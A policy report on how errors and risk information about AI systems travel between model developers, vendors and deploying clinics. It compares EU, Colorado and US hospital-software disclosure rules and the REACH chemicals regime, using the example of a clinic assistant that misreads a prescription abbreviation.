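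The clinic manager then sends the vendor the message, the draft, the prescription and the version number. The vendor finds the cause and has the software spell out abbreviations before the model reads them. Every clinic that uses the assistant gets the fix, which protects future patients. But unless the vendor also explains why it made the change, the clinics won't know to look for patients who have already received the wrong advice and may still be taking four tablets a day.

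The vendor may not pass the report on to the developer. To reproduce the error, the developer might need the original text, which contains a patient's medical details. In *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models*, Pratt and Tanjaya list privacy rules, contracts, competition and fear of legal scrutiny among the reasons companies don't share information with each other. They also found no agreement on who should collect and share it, so each company can say the job is another's. The vendor could avoid the privacy problem by inventing a prescription that produces the same error, but it would have to spend time on a fault it has already fixed for its own customers.

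If the developer does receive the report, it may correct its next model, but it may not know which hospitals use products built on the current one. It could warn its direct customers and ask them to pass the warning on. A clinic using a rival vendor's assistant will hear about the problem only if each company in between does so.

### What the largest developers share

The *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) reviews what developers publish about the effects of their models after release. It was produced by Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that large technology companies helped to found, and draws on more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports. It covers 13 providers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to Smith's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026). The reviewers divided four broad practices into 19 specific processes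 and rated the progress of both the leading companies and the rest.

| Practice | Progress by the leaders | Progress by the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing information on how people use models | Significant | Limited in one table, moderate in another |
| Supporting and sharing research on effects on society | Moderate | Moderate |
| Reporting incidents and breaches of usage policies | Moderate | Limited |
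| Sharing feedback from users | Moderate | Moderate |

Information on usage has improved the most. Providers that run their own services can now study how and why people use their models without compromising privacy, and the public has more usage data than ever before. The clinics' vendor could learn from such data that many people ask a model about medicines, but not how many of them got a wrong dose.

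Partnership on AI concluded that the prevalence of harms and serious incidents remains unknown. Providers voluntarily reported some security incidents but often overlooked broader harms to users and society. They also prioritized collecting feedback on security risks over other safety concerns. A hospital employee who finds a way to steal data through a model may therefore have a clearer way to report it to the developer than a nurse who finds that the model misreads "qd". The review examined public documentation, so providers may know more about harms than they have made public, but that doesn't help a clinic they haven't told.

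Public incident databases fill only part of the gap. Two of the best known rely on news articles, and *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that they lack the activity logs, system details and tool information an investigator would need.

New government efforts in the United States mostly concern developers. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, describes how a White House task force said in October that developers must disclose incidents immediately, then put an official in charge of designing the disclosure process. AI labs would report to federal officials. These reports might eventually lead to warnings for deployers, but the process Hoefer describes doesn't give one clinic a way to warn another.

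### Sharing incidents among deployers

Healthcare has a working channel in ECRI's Problem Reporting Network, which has collected reports of faulty medical devices and technology since 1972. In 2026, ECRI expanded it to include AI errors. Reporting is free and confidential. ECRI's experts investigate each report and tell the sender what they found. If they identify a safety risk, they send a hazard report with advice to manufacturers, healthcare providers and regulators. A warning about "qd" could reach clinics that use a different vendor. ECRI had begun receiving reports about AI by November, according to Health Data Management, but it is too early to know how well the network works for AI errors.

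The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, and CHAI also encourage voluntary reporting. According to the National Law Review, they advise sending reports without patients' identities to existing patient safety organisations and contributing to a CHAI registry that pools such reports. Deployers in other fields have fewer options. *FLARE-AI* (2026) lists several public forms for reporting AI problems, including one for deliberate attacks and others for incidents in general. But a bank or a school would still need someone to investigate its report and warn similar organisations.

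A clinic group still has good reasons not to report an incident. A patient's lawyer could use the report in court, a local newspaper could write about it, and a careless description could identify the patient. Writing it also takes an hour of the manager's time, and most of the benefit goes to other clinics. Participants in the NIST workshops likewise complained of a "lack of incentives to report incidents".

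Aviation has dealt with some of these fears by separating the people who collect reports from those who punish mistakes. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can suspend a pilot's licence, so NASA runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System on its behalf and keeps reports confidential, as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes. Under FAA policy, a pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty. This protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

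Medicine has used similar protections. US law generally keeps reports that healthcare providers prepare for a patient safety organisation out of lawsuits. The protection doesn't cover ordinary medical records, so patients keep that evidence. The patient safety organisation that ECRI runs with the Institute for Safe Medication Practices has gathered more than 8 million reports of safety events. This is good evidence that providers will report in large numbers through a confidential channel, but it doesn't show what share of events they report or how many they would have reported without the protection.

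Confidentiality alone hasn't solved under-reporting. ECRI still attributes it to complicated reporting systems and workplaces where staff don't feel safe speaking up, according to TechTarget (2026). A law that protects the clinic won't reassure a nurse who expects her manager to blame her for sending the thyroid reply.

Near misses are easier to discuss because nobody was hurt, and they are also more common. If the assistant drafts 24 wrong doses a month and staff catch 18, the clinics can learn from 18 near misses as well as the six errors that reached patients. Sidhu and colleagues note that other high-risk fields routinely collect near misses, but that no widely adopted system does so for AI. The clinics could start by adding a button that lets nurses mark a draft as dangerous in one click, and by promising not to use these reports to judge the nurses' work.

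Deployers can also share an incident without sharing details about the patient. They could report that the assistant read "qd" as four times a day, and give the product, version and date. That same afternoon, another clinic group could search its sent replies for "four times a day" and phone anyone who had received the wrong instructions.

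## What laws require developers to tell deployers

A clinic that warns others about "qd" does so voluntarily, and most suppliers answer a clinic's questions voluntarily too. A few laws make parts of this mandatory. The European Union's AI Act covers the widest range of systems, but its main disclosure duties don't apply yet. Colorado's law on automated decisions takes effect on 1 January 2027. A US federal rule already requires hospital software to display facts about its predictive tools, but that requirement ends on 28 December 2026. Purchasing rules such as OMB's instead bind the agencies that buy the systems.

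### High-risk systems in the European Union

Most duties in the AI Act concern systems it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, gives examples such as software that scores exams, sorts CVs or rates applicants for credit, and states that most AI systems pose little or no risk.

If the clinics were in Dublin, their urgency flag might count as high-risk. The Act lists emergency patient triage as a high-risk use, though a vendor could argue that sorting a clinic's inbox is not emergency triage. The flag might also be a medical device, and AI in products that need an outside safety assessment can be high-risk. Drafting replies is not on the list. The clinics should therefore ask the vendor in writing how it classifies each function. A vendor that decides a listed use is not high-risk must record its reasons, but it has to give that record only to the authorities,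 not to its customers.

The Act calls the firm that puts a system on the market under its own name the "provider", which for the assistant means the vendor. Article 13 requires the provider of a high-risk system to supply instructions for use that cover:

- the system's intended purpose, and foreseeable circumstances in which its use could endanger people's health, safety or rights;
- its level of accuracy, the measure behind that figure, and known circumstances that could change it;
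- where appropriate, its performance for particular groups of people, and relevant facts about its input and training data;
- any changes that the provider has already planned;
- the human oversight and maintenance that the system needs, and how to keep its logs.

The clinics would have a right to an accuracy figure, but the vendor chooses the measure, so the figure could be as uninformative as "97% accurate". The Act also requires the instructions to help deployers interpret the system's output, so a regulator might reject a figure that misleads them. The phrase "where appropriate" leaves room to argue over whether the vendor must report separate results for older patients or those who write in Portuguese. A vendor that never tested the flag in Portuguese may say that a separate result was not appropriate, and the clinics would have to persuade the vendor or a regulator otherwise.

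The instructions accompany the product, so the Act doesn't entitle the clinics to read them while still comparing vendors. The clinics have a strong reason to ask for them early, because Article 26 obliges deployers to follow the instructions. If these require a nurse to read every unflagged message on the day it arrives, a group that takes three days to read them is breaking the law as well as taking a risk. Deployers must also assign oversight to competent people, monitor the system, and keep the logs they control for at least six months.

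Some deployers must also carry out the fundamental rights impact assessment under Article 27. These are mainly public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and firms that use AI to assess credit or to price life and health insurance. The assessment describes the process in which the organisation will use the system, for how long and how often, who could be affected and how they could be harmed, who will oversee the system, and what will happen if something goes wrong. Much of this would already be in the clinics' description of their setting and their table of harms. The deployer draws on the vendor's instructions and reports the result to a national authority. But Article 27 gives the deployer no further right to information, so a fact missing from the instructions may also be missing from the assessment.

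None of these duties helps a clinic buying an assistant now. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed most of the high-risk duties until December 2027 for the uses the Act lists, and until August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. A system on the market before the relevant date is generally exempt until the vendor significantly changes its design. Until the duties apply, a buyer can get the same information only by contract, for example with the Commission's model clauses.

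### What model developers owe to vendors

The Act's rules for general-purpose models came into force sooner. Since August 2025, Article 53 has required the developer of a new general-purpose model to give documentation to firms that intend to build the model into their own AI systems. Models already on the market by then have until August 2027. Annex XII sets out the minimum contents:

- the tasks the model is meant for, and the kinds of system a firm can build it into;
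- its acceptable use policy and licence;
- its release date, how the developer distributes it, and the relevant software versions;
- its architecture, number of parameters, and the form and maximum size of its inputs and outputs;
- the technical means needed to integrate it;
- the type and origin of its training, testing and validation data, and how the developer selected them.

Article 53 entitles the clinics' vendor to this documentation, but not the clinics or any other deployer that buys a finished product. A deployer can ask the vendor to pass the documents on, but the developer may have shared them in confidence. Sometimes the vendor could still answer the question without revealing anything secret. For instance, it can tell the clinics if the developer's acceptable use policy forbids medical triage.

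If the clinics' IT department instead built its own assistant by connecting a model to the patient records, the clinics would be integrating the model, so the developer would owe them the documentation. The clinics could also take on the duties of a provider, including any duty to write instructions and test for accuracy.

Annex XII requires the developer to explain what the model is for and broadly what went into it, but not to give an error rate, such as how often the model gets a dose wrong. Article 53 more generally requires enough information for a firm to understand the model's "capabilities and limitations", and a vendor could use that phrase to ask for test results. Free and open-source models are exempt unless they are powerful enough for the Act to treat them as a systemic risk, so a vendor that builds on a smaller open model may have no documents to request.

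Developers of general-purpose models must also publish a summary of the content they used for training. A company that only deploys AI can read this summary without having to request it. The clinics could use it to decide whether to worry about the model's performance in Portuguese, but they couldn't work out a failure rate from it, or from fuller dataset documentation.

### Reports of serious incidents

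From the same delayed dates, the AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to a national authority. These include deaths, serious harm to health, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The provider generally has 15 days after learning of an incident, or 10 days if someone has died. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately tell the provider, and then the authority. For many AI medical devices, the existing device rules govern reports of physical harm instead.

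The patient who took her thyroid tablet four times a day shows how much this would leave out. If she needed hospital treatment, the clinics would probably have to report it. If she noticed her racing heart early and recovered at home, they might not have to. A nurse who caught the error in a draft would have nothing to report, even though the same software fault caused the error in all three cases.

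A report to an authority also doesn't automatically reach other clinics. If the vendor concludes that its system breaks the Act's requirements, it has to correct or withdraw the system and inform deployers where applicable. But if it treats a confusion over "qd" as an ordinary bug in a system that was compliant throughout, it could fix the bug without telling other clinics. Developers of models with systemic risk separately report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office, but that doesn't give deployers a right to the reports either.

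### Colorado's list for developers

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers technology that materially influences a "consequential decision" about a person. These decisions concern access to education, jobs, housing, credit, insurance, health care or essential public services, or sometimes the terms on which they are offered. The law's definition of a developer includes firms that sell this technology, so it covers many of the vendors in this report.

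The law wouldn't help the clinics with their message assistant. It exempts health providers that operate in Colorado under the federal health privacy law, HIPAA, and the firms that serve them. They only have to give patients a general notice that they use advanced technologies, plus some further information if AI helps decide who gets financial assistance. The law also leaves out devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees. But the exemption for health providers doesn't extend to employment. If the clinics bought software that ranks applicants for nursing jobs, its vendor would have to supply five things under section 6-1-1702:

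1. a general statement of the intended uses and of known harmful or inappropriate uses;
2. the categories of training data, including personal data, as far as the developer knows them;
3. known limitations, including known risks and circumstances in which nobody should use the system;
4. instructions for use, monitoring and, where applicable, human review;
5. the information a deployer needs for its own notices to the people affected.

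The fifth item would let the clinics learn which version of the software they run. When the software contributes to an applicant's rejection, the clinics must offer a way to request its name, developer and version number, and the types and sources of personal data it used. They need the vendor to give them this information. They may still not learn which underlying model the software uses.

None of the five items requires a performance figure. A vendor could satisfy the part about limitations by writing that rankings "may be less reliable for applicants who trained abroad." That sentence would be true whether the software wrongly placed 5% or 40% of such applicants at the bottom of the list. At 5%, the clinics might just ask a person to reread those applications, but at 40% they shouldn't use the rankings for these applicants at all.

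The 2024 law that it replaces, Senate Bill 24-205, went further. It required developers to describe how they had evaluated a system's performance and reduced the risk of discrimination before the sale, and how they had checked the training data for bias. It named model cards and dataset cards as possible ways to deliver this information. Deployers had to write impact assessments that included the metrics they used to judge performance. Like its replacement, the 2024 law didn't explicitly require an error rate, but a developer that has to explain how it tested a system will find it harder to leave out the result.

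The older law also dealt with problems that appeared after a sale. A developer that discovered its system had probably caused discrimination had 90 days to tell the attorney general and every deployer it knew of. The 2026 law has no equivalent, though it does require developers to tell deployers when they change a system's stated limitations. Deployers might learn of a newly discovered risk that way, but the law sets no fixed deadline.

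The new law is stronger on updates than many contracts. Developers must notify each deployer within a "reasonable time" of any update that is likely to materially affect the system's output or performance in its intended use. A change to the default settings can count. If an update made a hiring tool noticeably worse at reading Portuguese CVs, the vendor would have to send a notice if it knew or should have known about the effect. Public release notes are enough if the vendor also tells each deployer directly that they exist. But the law doesn't require notice before the change, so the clinics might read about it after a week of bad rankings.

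The law also says that "if information is withheld, the developer shall notify the deployer". This could help deployers interpret missing information, since a notice would at least confirm that the information exists. However, the sentence appears in the fifth item, so a developer might argue that it covers only the facts needed for notices to applicants. It also doesn't require developers to disclose that they never measured something.

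Several limits keep the duties away from firms further up the supply chain:

- A company that makes a component, such as a language model, counts as a developer only if it designed, marketed or contracted the component for this kind of system. If a vendor builds the model into a hiring tool without the company's actual knowledge, the company owes nothing.
- A general chatbot falls outside the law if nobody sells, configures or intends it for consequential decisions and its acceptable use policy forbids them.
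- A developer owes documents only for uses that it marketed, configured, sold or licensed the system for.

The limits are reasonable for a developer that doesn't know what a customer is doing. They also mean that if a clinic manager pastes 60 nurses' CVs into an ordinary chatbot and asks for the best five, the developer doesn't have to tell the clinic anything about how well the chatbot ranks nurses.

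The documents also affect liability. In a discrimination case, a Colorado court must divide fault between developer and deployer, and the developer is liable only if the deployer used the system as intended, documented or agreed. A vendor that lists many inappropriate uses therefore protects itself as well as warning the clinics. The clinics should read the list before signing, because it may include a use they were counting on. The law partly offsets the vendor's protection by voiding contract terms that make one side pay for the other's discrimination.

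Only the state attorney general can enforce the disclosure duties. If the attorney general thinks a developer can fix a violation, the office first gives the developer notice and 60 days to fix it, unless the developer broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. The legislature gave the state's law department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would take two-fifths of a full-time job. With that budget, the attorney general is unlikely to read many developers' documents unless someone complains.

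The law also requires the attorney general to adopt rules by 1 January 2027 on what deployers tell people after an adverse decision and how those people can seek a correction or a human review. The attorney general may write other rules, for instance on what "materially influence" means, but does not have to set a standard for developers' documents. Each developer may therefore decide how much detail a "known limitation" needs.

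### The label on US hospital software

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), certifies health-record software. Certification is voluntary, but Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports that more than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians use certified products. ONC can therefore reach most of the market by adding a condition of certification, without a new law.

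ONC used this power in its 2024 rule, HTI-1, which required software makers to show users 31 facts about each predictive tool they supplied. These facts, called source attributes, are the ones the clinics could copy into a contract. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) gives the deadline as 31 December 2024. People soon called the list of facts a model card, although it described a tool for clinical use rather than a general-purpose model.

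The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) sorts the attributes into nine groups: the tool's purpose, details of its output, uses to avoid, what went into its development, how the developer worked towards fairness, outside validation, performance measures, maintenance, and the update schedule. The attributes also included who had paid for the tool, which matters because a hospital may read its recommendations differently if the company that funded it profits from them.

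Whether the clinics' assistant needed a label depended on what it did and who supplied it. ONC's definition, quoted in Crowell & Moring's *Taking a Closer Look at ONC's AI Transparency Regulations* (2024), covered technology that learns from training data and produces a "prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation, or analysis" to support decisions. The urgency flag seems to fit because it classifies messages, but a drafted reply about parking does not. The labeling duty applied to tools supplied as part of certified software, according to Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026). The clinics could expect a label if they bought the flag from the maker of their record software, but they might have to ask for the same facts in the contract if they bought it from another company and connected it themselves.

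When a law does cover a system, the three regimes would answer different questions from the clinics' list.

| The clinics' question | EU instructions for high-risk systems | Colorado documents | US hospital software label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which uses should we avoid? | Foreseeable risks | Known inappropriate uses | Uses to avoid |
| How often does it fail? | Accuracy, on a measure the vendor chooses | No figure required | Performance measures |
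| How well does it work for older patients? | Where appropriate | Only as a known limitation | Partly, through facts on fairness and validation |
| What data trained it? | Where relevant | Categories, as far as known | Yes |
| What changed last month? | Planned changes and maintenance | Notice of material updates | Schedule of updates |
| What went wrong at other clinics? | Not directly | Not required | Not required |

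The hospital label came closest to what a clinical buyer needs because it was the only one of these documents written for clinical tools. But it described how the tool performed in the developer's tests, not in the buyer's own setting.

### Why the government withdrew the label

HHS proposed removing the label in *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2025), published on 29 December 2025, almost a year after the deadline. ONC published the final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), known as HTI-5, on 28 October 2026. The rule takes effect on 28 December, with some parts following on 1 January 2027, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review by GAO, Congress's auditor.

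HTI-5 removes the requirements to display source attributes and keep them up to date. Pennic (2026) explains in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* that software makers also no longer have to apply and review risk management for their predictive tools as a condition of certification. A hospital therefore loses both this information and a federal check on whether the developer was watching for a decline in performance.

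ONC argues that lighter rules will give developers more time to work on what healthcare providers need, and that lower barriers to certification will bring more competition and choice. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability* says that, for the label, the proposal cited a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness and the White House's policy of deregulating AI. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) reports the final reasons: clinicians rarely opened the model cards during care, the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and a federal rule against discrimination.

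Two years earlier, ONC's *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) had urged clinicians to tell their managers and software makers to "show me the source attributes!" It also pointed out that the attributes could help clinicians comply with that same rule against discrimination. The rule still requires clinics to avoid discriminatory use of decision tools, but their software makers no longer have to show them those attributes. The FDA can't fill the whole gap because, as Nonalgorithmic points out, many tools inside health records fall outside its review of medical devices.

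The government expects HTI-5 to save $1.55 billion. The rule removes 14 of the programme's 60 certification criteria and revises seven, and model cards were part of just one of those seven, so this figure doesn't measure the cost of model cards alone. It adds up savings that HHS estimates at $108.1 million a year, starting in 2027 and continuing forever, with later savings discounted by 7% a year. Dividing $108.1 million by 0.07 gives about $1.54 billion. Model cards' share of the savings could be large or small, since each software maker had to build a screen for them and keep the contents current for every tool.

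*HHS Cut 14 Health IT Rules, Not 34* (Gayed, 2026), an investment newsletter that welcomes the change, adds that ONC had seen no benefits that justified the cost, and that the requirements affected a relatively limited group of developers. If few developers had predictive tools to label, few hospitals had labels to use, but the total cost of the labels should also have been modest.

Software makers were pleased with the rule as a whole. On the day of its release, the EHR Association (2026), which represents them, welcomed several of ONC's changes in a statement that didn't mention model cards. Its members were still studying the rule, so the omission is weak evidence of how burdensome they found the cards.

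Most of the commenters who addressed the label wanted to keep it, according to Nonalgorithmic. They included large buyers, users and a state law officer:

- The American Hospital Association disagreed with the plan to remove the label, TechTarget reported, although it supported ONC's wider effort to drop duplicate requirements.
- The American College of Physicians (2026) warned that less clarity about whether tools suited particular patients could weaken clinicians' trust and raise the cost of liability. It was open to a different system, with requirements that depend on risk and clear accountability for developers.
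- The California Attorney General (2026) objected in a letter of 27 February and compared the model card to a nutrition label.

The comparison to nutrition labels is a good one, but it also supports ONC's position. Many shoppers never read the label, while a few with allergies read every word. Counting how many shoppers read it wouldn't show how much it helps those few. It also wouldn't show whether that benefit was worth the cost of printing the label on everything, which was ONC's concern.

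ONC had also planned to remove all 13 of the programme's privacy and security criteria, but kept them after most commenters objected. According to Gayed, providers argued that without a federal requirement they would have to check for these features themselves, and that small and rural providers have the least power to get them into a contract. Gayed defends treating the label differently, arguing that buyers can't easily verify security, whereas the market can determine how vendors explain their AI.

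The distinction is weaker than Gayed suggests. A rural clinic can't easily verify which patients a vendor used to test a sepsis model, and it has no more bargaining power to get test results than to get encryption. A better defence of ONC's choice is that a security feature, unlike a label, protects patients even if nobody reads about it.

### What the label's short life can show

The finding that clinicians rarely opened the label seems plausible. A nurse who sees a sepsis alert has to decide how to treat a patient, and knowing who funded the model won't help. This counts against a rule that puts the information on a bedside screen. But according to Nonalgorithmic, some commenters argued that the label's real readers were the hospital teams that choose, buy and oversee software, and those teams don't need to open it often.

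A label can change patient care even when few people open it, so a low view count doesn't show that the label failed. Suppose a sepsis alert appears 50,000 times a year in one hospital, and clinicians open its label 20 times. Before the launch, six members of a safety committee each open the label once, notice that the developer tested the tool only on adults, and keep it off the children's ward. A usage log would show 26 views against 50,000 alerts, but not that six of those views led to the committee's decision.

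Some evidence suggests that such teams did use the label. *Appendix C — ONC HTI-1* requires the 31 attributes in its checklist for approving clinical AI, and describes several large academic centres that adopted the format for their own tools. These are the hospitals with the most staff for the job, and the evidence doesn't show how many others did the same, or whether any committee rejected a tool because of what it read.

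Two years was also a short time to look for a benefit. Hospitals keep record software for many years, so many had bought their predictive tools before the first labels appeared. A committee that receives a label after its hospital has signed a contract can restrict the tool or monitor it more closely, but it can no longer switch vendors cheaply. The next round of purchases would have been a more natural test, but many hospitals hadn't begun that round when HHS proposed to end the requirement.

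Even with more time, researchers would have struggled to isolate the label's effect. Nearly all hospitals use certified software, so there was no large comparison group of similar hospitals unaffected by the rule. Comparing hospitals over time is also difficult. More hospitals were evaluating their models for accuracy in 2024 than in 2023, but that rise came before the deadline, so researchers can't attribute it to hospitals reading the finished labels.

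The label may also have influenced the developers who wrote it. A developer that has to fill in a line for outside validation may decide to carry out the validation first, and encouraging this was part of the original case for datasheets. Counting how often clinicians opened a screen can't detect this effect. But developers may equally have filled in the lines with whatever they already had.

Some of the most useful facts would never have been on a label anyway. Nonalgorithmic describes a Medicare pilot in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and clinicians then approved 22 of every 38 that it hadn't, raising the total to 84%. The figures became public because the government kept records of the pilot and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a campaign group, sued to obtain them. No developer could have put these figures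 on a label before launch, because they depended on what the reviewers did.

From 28 December, hospitals that want the 31 attributes will have to negotiate for them in their contracts, and some will succeed. Researchers could then compare those hospitals with others that use the same tools. They would have to account for differences in staffing, because a hospital able to win such a contract term probably also has more staff to test its models.

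## What a wider disclosure duty would require

Clinics with little bargaining power may never get the test results and change notices they ask for, and a law could require suppliers to provide them. But a general duty to "be transparent about risks" would be impossible to judge, because a vendor could comply by sending a brochure and nobody could work out what the duty would cost. A useful duty has to specify who sends which facts to whom, how often, and how an authority would find out if they didn't.

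Open-ended questions tend to produce vague answers. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) studied 39 "FactSheets" completed by vendors for the GovAI Coalition, a group of US state and local governments. The form has 23 questions and asks vendors how well their systems perform. Twenty-one of the completed forms contained no results, and 18 of those mentioned a measure such as accuracy without giving a number. One vendor that did give a number wrote "90% response accuracy based on internal testing" but did not say what the test contained. The forms were voluntary and many were public, so a legal duty might get more information from vendors, but only if it required the number of errors, the number of cases and the version tested.

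### Six parts of a duty

The periods in this draft are suggestions.

| Part | Who sends it, and to whom | How often | How an authority could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test results by type of setting | Developer to vendors; vendor to deployers | Before a sale, after each major change, and at least yearly | A laboratory has new judges mark a random sample of the cases |
| List of unsuitable settings | Developer to vendors; vendor to deployers | Before a sale, then within 30 days of a new finding | Compare the list with test results, incidents and advertising |
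| Test access | Vendor to serious buyers and current customers | Four weeks before signing; two weeks before a major change | Inspectors pose as buyers |
| Change notices with results before and after | Developer to vendors; vendor to deployers | 30 days ahead, except for urgent safety fixes | A laboratory runs the same messages weekly and looks for unannounced changes |
| Pooled incident reports | An independent body to all deployers of similar systems | Every three months, or within two days if people are in danger | Compare the reports with a few deployers' own records |
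| Reports back | Deployers to the vendor and the independent body; vendor to developer | Every three months, or within three days of a serious incident | Audit a random few, including some that report no errors |

A type of setting would combine a task with a few conditions that often change the results, such as the language, the patients' ages, and whether the model draws on documents. A vendor's entry might read "Nurses judged 14 doses wrong in 600 English drafts for adults, written by a model with access to clinic leaflets".

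Vendors should give a reason, such as a test result or an incident, for each setting they list as unsuitable. Otherwise a cautious vendor could list almost every setting. The law should also stop a vendor from advertising its assistant to clinics while listing medical use as unsuitable.

The vendor should pass on the developer's results unedited, because errors can build up when each company works from the previous one's summary. *AI Supply Chains* (2025) describes a similar problem with explanations of a system's predictions. A company that can't examine the model has to build its explanation on those of the companies before it, so these explanations can become less reliable at each step.

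Deployers would have to write only one part, the reports back. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess risks throughout a model's life, although they usually can't see the harms in a particular deployment. Deployers can see more of these harms if they look. A clinic group that reports no wrong doses among 40,000 messages a month probably isn't checking, so auditors should visit some of the deployers that report no harms.

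### How other proposals divide the work

The fullest proposal for splitting duties between developers and deployers is *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (Raman, Shen and colleagues, 2025). The paper argues that regulators can't set one fair outcome for a general-purpose model, because what is fair depends on how people use it. It would instead require companies to collect and share the information that others need to find and correct unfair treatment.

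Raman and colleagues propose two main duties for "providers", the companies that make a general-purpose model available to others. Providers would study how their training choices affect different groups of people, and disclose who uses their models and in what fields. A provider that couldn't afford the research would have to disclose enough for outsiders to do it. They don't ask for details of the training data, partly because companies often treat these as trade secrets and partly because researchers don't yet know how to interpret them. The clinics had the same trouble with interpretation when they tried to turn a percentage of Portuguese text into an error rate.

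Deployers would disclose which social groups their users belong to, how the system stores and uses personal history, and what people use it for. They would also test the system before and after launch, on real and artificial cases, with their own staff and outside testers. Raman and colleagues would let only auditors and public agencies see the data on social groups.

The proposal defines a "deployer" as a company that builds a model into an application, which would include the clinics' vendor. The clinics might also count, since the definition includes internal applications, but the proposal doesn't distinguish between them and the vendor. It also directs most of the information to researchers, regulators and the public, so no one would have to send the clinics an error rate on dose questions. It would still help the clinics, because if the developer knew which vendors used its model, and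 for what, it could warn all those vendors when one clinic discovered that the model misreads "qd".

Kuehnert and colleagues trust documents less. They recommend using vendors' forms to start a conversation, then relying on independent audits, trials and the experience of other buyers. One official recalled a vendor that answered openly because it trusted the agency and "knew it wasn't a 'gotcha.'" A legal duty could weaken that trust if vendors start having lawyers review every answer, but clinics without such a relationship have less to lose.

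*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* favours starting with information that companies already have, because sharing it costs much less than producing it. On that principle, companies should share change notices and incident counts first, and test results for each type of setting later. But the clinics most need the test results, which may not exist yet. Schnurr's plan, which sorts information by sensitivity, would work with any of these proposals, since it mainly determines who may see each item.

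### A working precedent in chemicals law

The EU already has a law that makes suppliers and business customers share information about risks in particular uses. REACH, its main chemicals regulation, applies to companies that make, mix or use chemicals. *Title V Downstream Users* (2011) sets out the customers' part, and the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) explains it in *How downstream users can handle exposure scenarios* (2016). For many hazardous substances, the process works like this:

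1. The supplier describes safe conditions for each "identified use", such as the largest daily amount or the ventilation needed. These descriptions, called exposure scenarios, come with the safety data sheet.
2. The customer compares them with what it does on its own site.
3. If its use isn't covered, the customer may describe that use to the supplier in writing. The supplier must assess it before the next delivery or within a month, whichever is later. If the supplier can't support the use for health or environmental reasons, it must explain why in writing to the customer and to ECHA.
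4. A customer whose use remains uncovered can adopt the described conditions, find another supplier or switch to a safer substance. Otherwise it must generally assess the risk itself within 12 months and notify ECHA within six.

Some customers, including those that use less than one tonne a year, don't have to write their own assessment, but they must still control the risks.

For example, ECHA imagines a maker of textile dyes whose supplier has described safe use of up to 50 kg of a substance a day. A large order will require 80 kg a day for a few weeks. If the supplier has provided a method for adjusting the limit, the dye maker may be able to show that its better pollution controls make up for the larger amount. If not, it has to choose one of the options in the fourth step.

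Under a similar rule, a vendor might state that it tested its assistant on English messages from adults. The clinics would write back that 5% of their messages are in Portuguese, and the vendor would have a month to send results, promise a test by a set date or refuse in writing. If it refused, the clinics could keep the assistant from handling Portuguese messages or run the test themselves. The vendor would need broader grounds for refusal than REACH allows, because testing every language a customer asks for could cost more than the contract is worth.

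### How well the chemicals rules work

ECHA's *Forum REF-5 Project Report* (2018) describes what inspectors found at 898 companies in 2017. Many of those in the middle of the supply chain were both customers and suppliers.

| Finding | Share of companies that answered |
|---|---|
| End users that had received no exposure scenarios | 24% of 519 |
| Those that had not asked their supplier why | 92% of 131 |
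| End users working outside the described conditions | 10% of 364 |
| Mid-chain companies with a use their supplier hadn't covered | 43% of 258 |
| Those that had not told their supplier | 70% of 110 |
| Suppliers that sent every customer the same set of scenarios | 77% of 456 |

Suppliers mostly got information to their customers, but customers sent much less back. Of the roughly 36 end users working outside the described conditions, only one had written its own assessment for this reason, though some of the others may have been exempt. Companies that didn't tell their supplier about an uncovered use broke no rule, because they had a right to do so but no duty. The inspectors chose companies to suit the project, so the percentages may not hold for the whole market.

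ECHA's *Overview on downstream user reports* also suggests that few customers complete the last step. Between May 2011 and December 2018, ECHA received 1,132 reports from 422 companies in all its member countries. It is unlikely that the numbers are this low because suppliers cover nearly every use, since the 2017 inspections found one company in ten working outside the conditions. By far the most common reason for writing an assessment was that the supplier had not covered the use even after the customer had described it.

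The inspectors in 2017 checked whether documents existed and agreed with each other, but not whether the advice was right. ECHA staff who looked at the suppliers' underlying risk reports found wrong exposure estimates and unclear safety measures. In 63% of the 190 reports that inspectors checked, suppliers had copied the scenarios exactly, so any errors reached customers. An AI disclosure duty could fail in the same way if the authority only confirmed that each vendor had filled in its form, so the draft has a laboratory judge some of the cases again.

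In 2023, inspectors examined more than 2,500 safety data sheets and found 35% non-compliant, according to an ECHA podcast. About 18% lacked exposure scenarios that the law required. An earlier project had found 52% non-compliant, but the inspectors checked different things each time, so it is hard to tell how much the sheets have improved. According to the Council of the European Union, the European Commission indicated in April 2026 that it would not pursue a planned revision of the law during its current term.

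### Where the comparison fails

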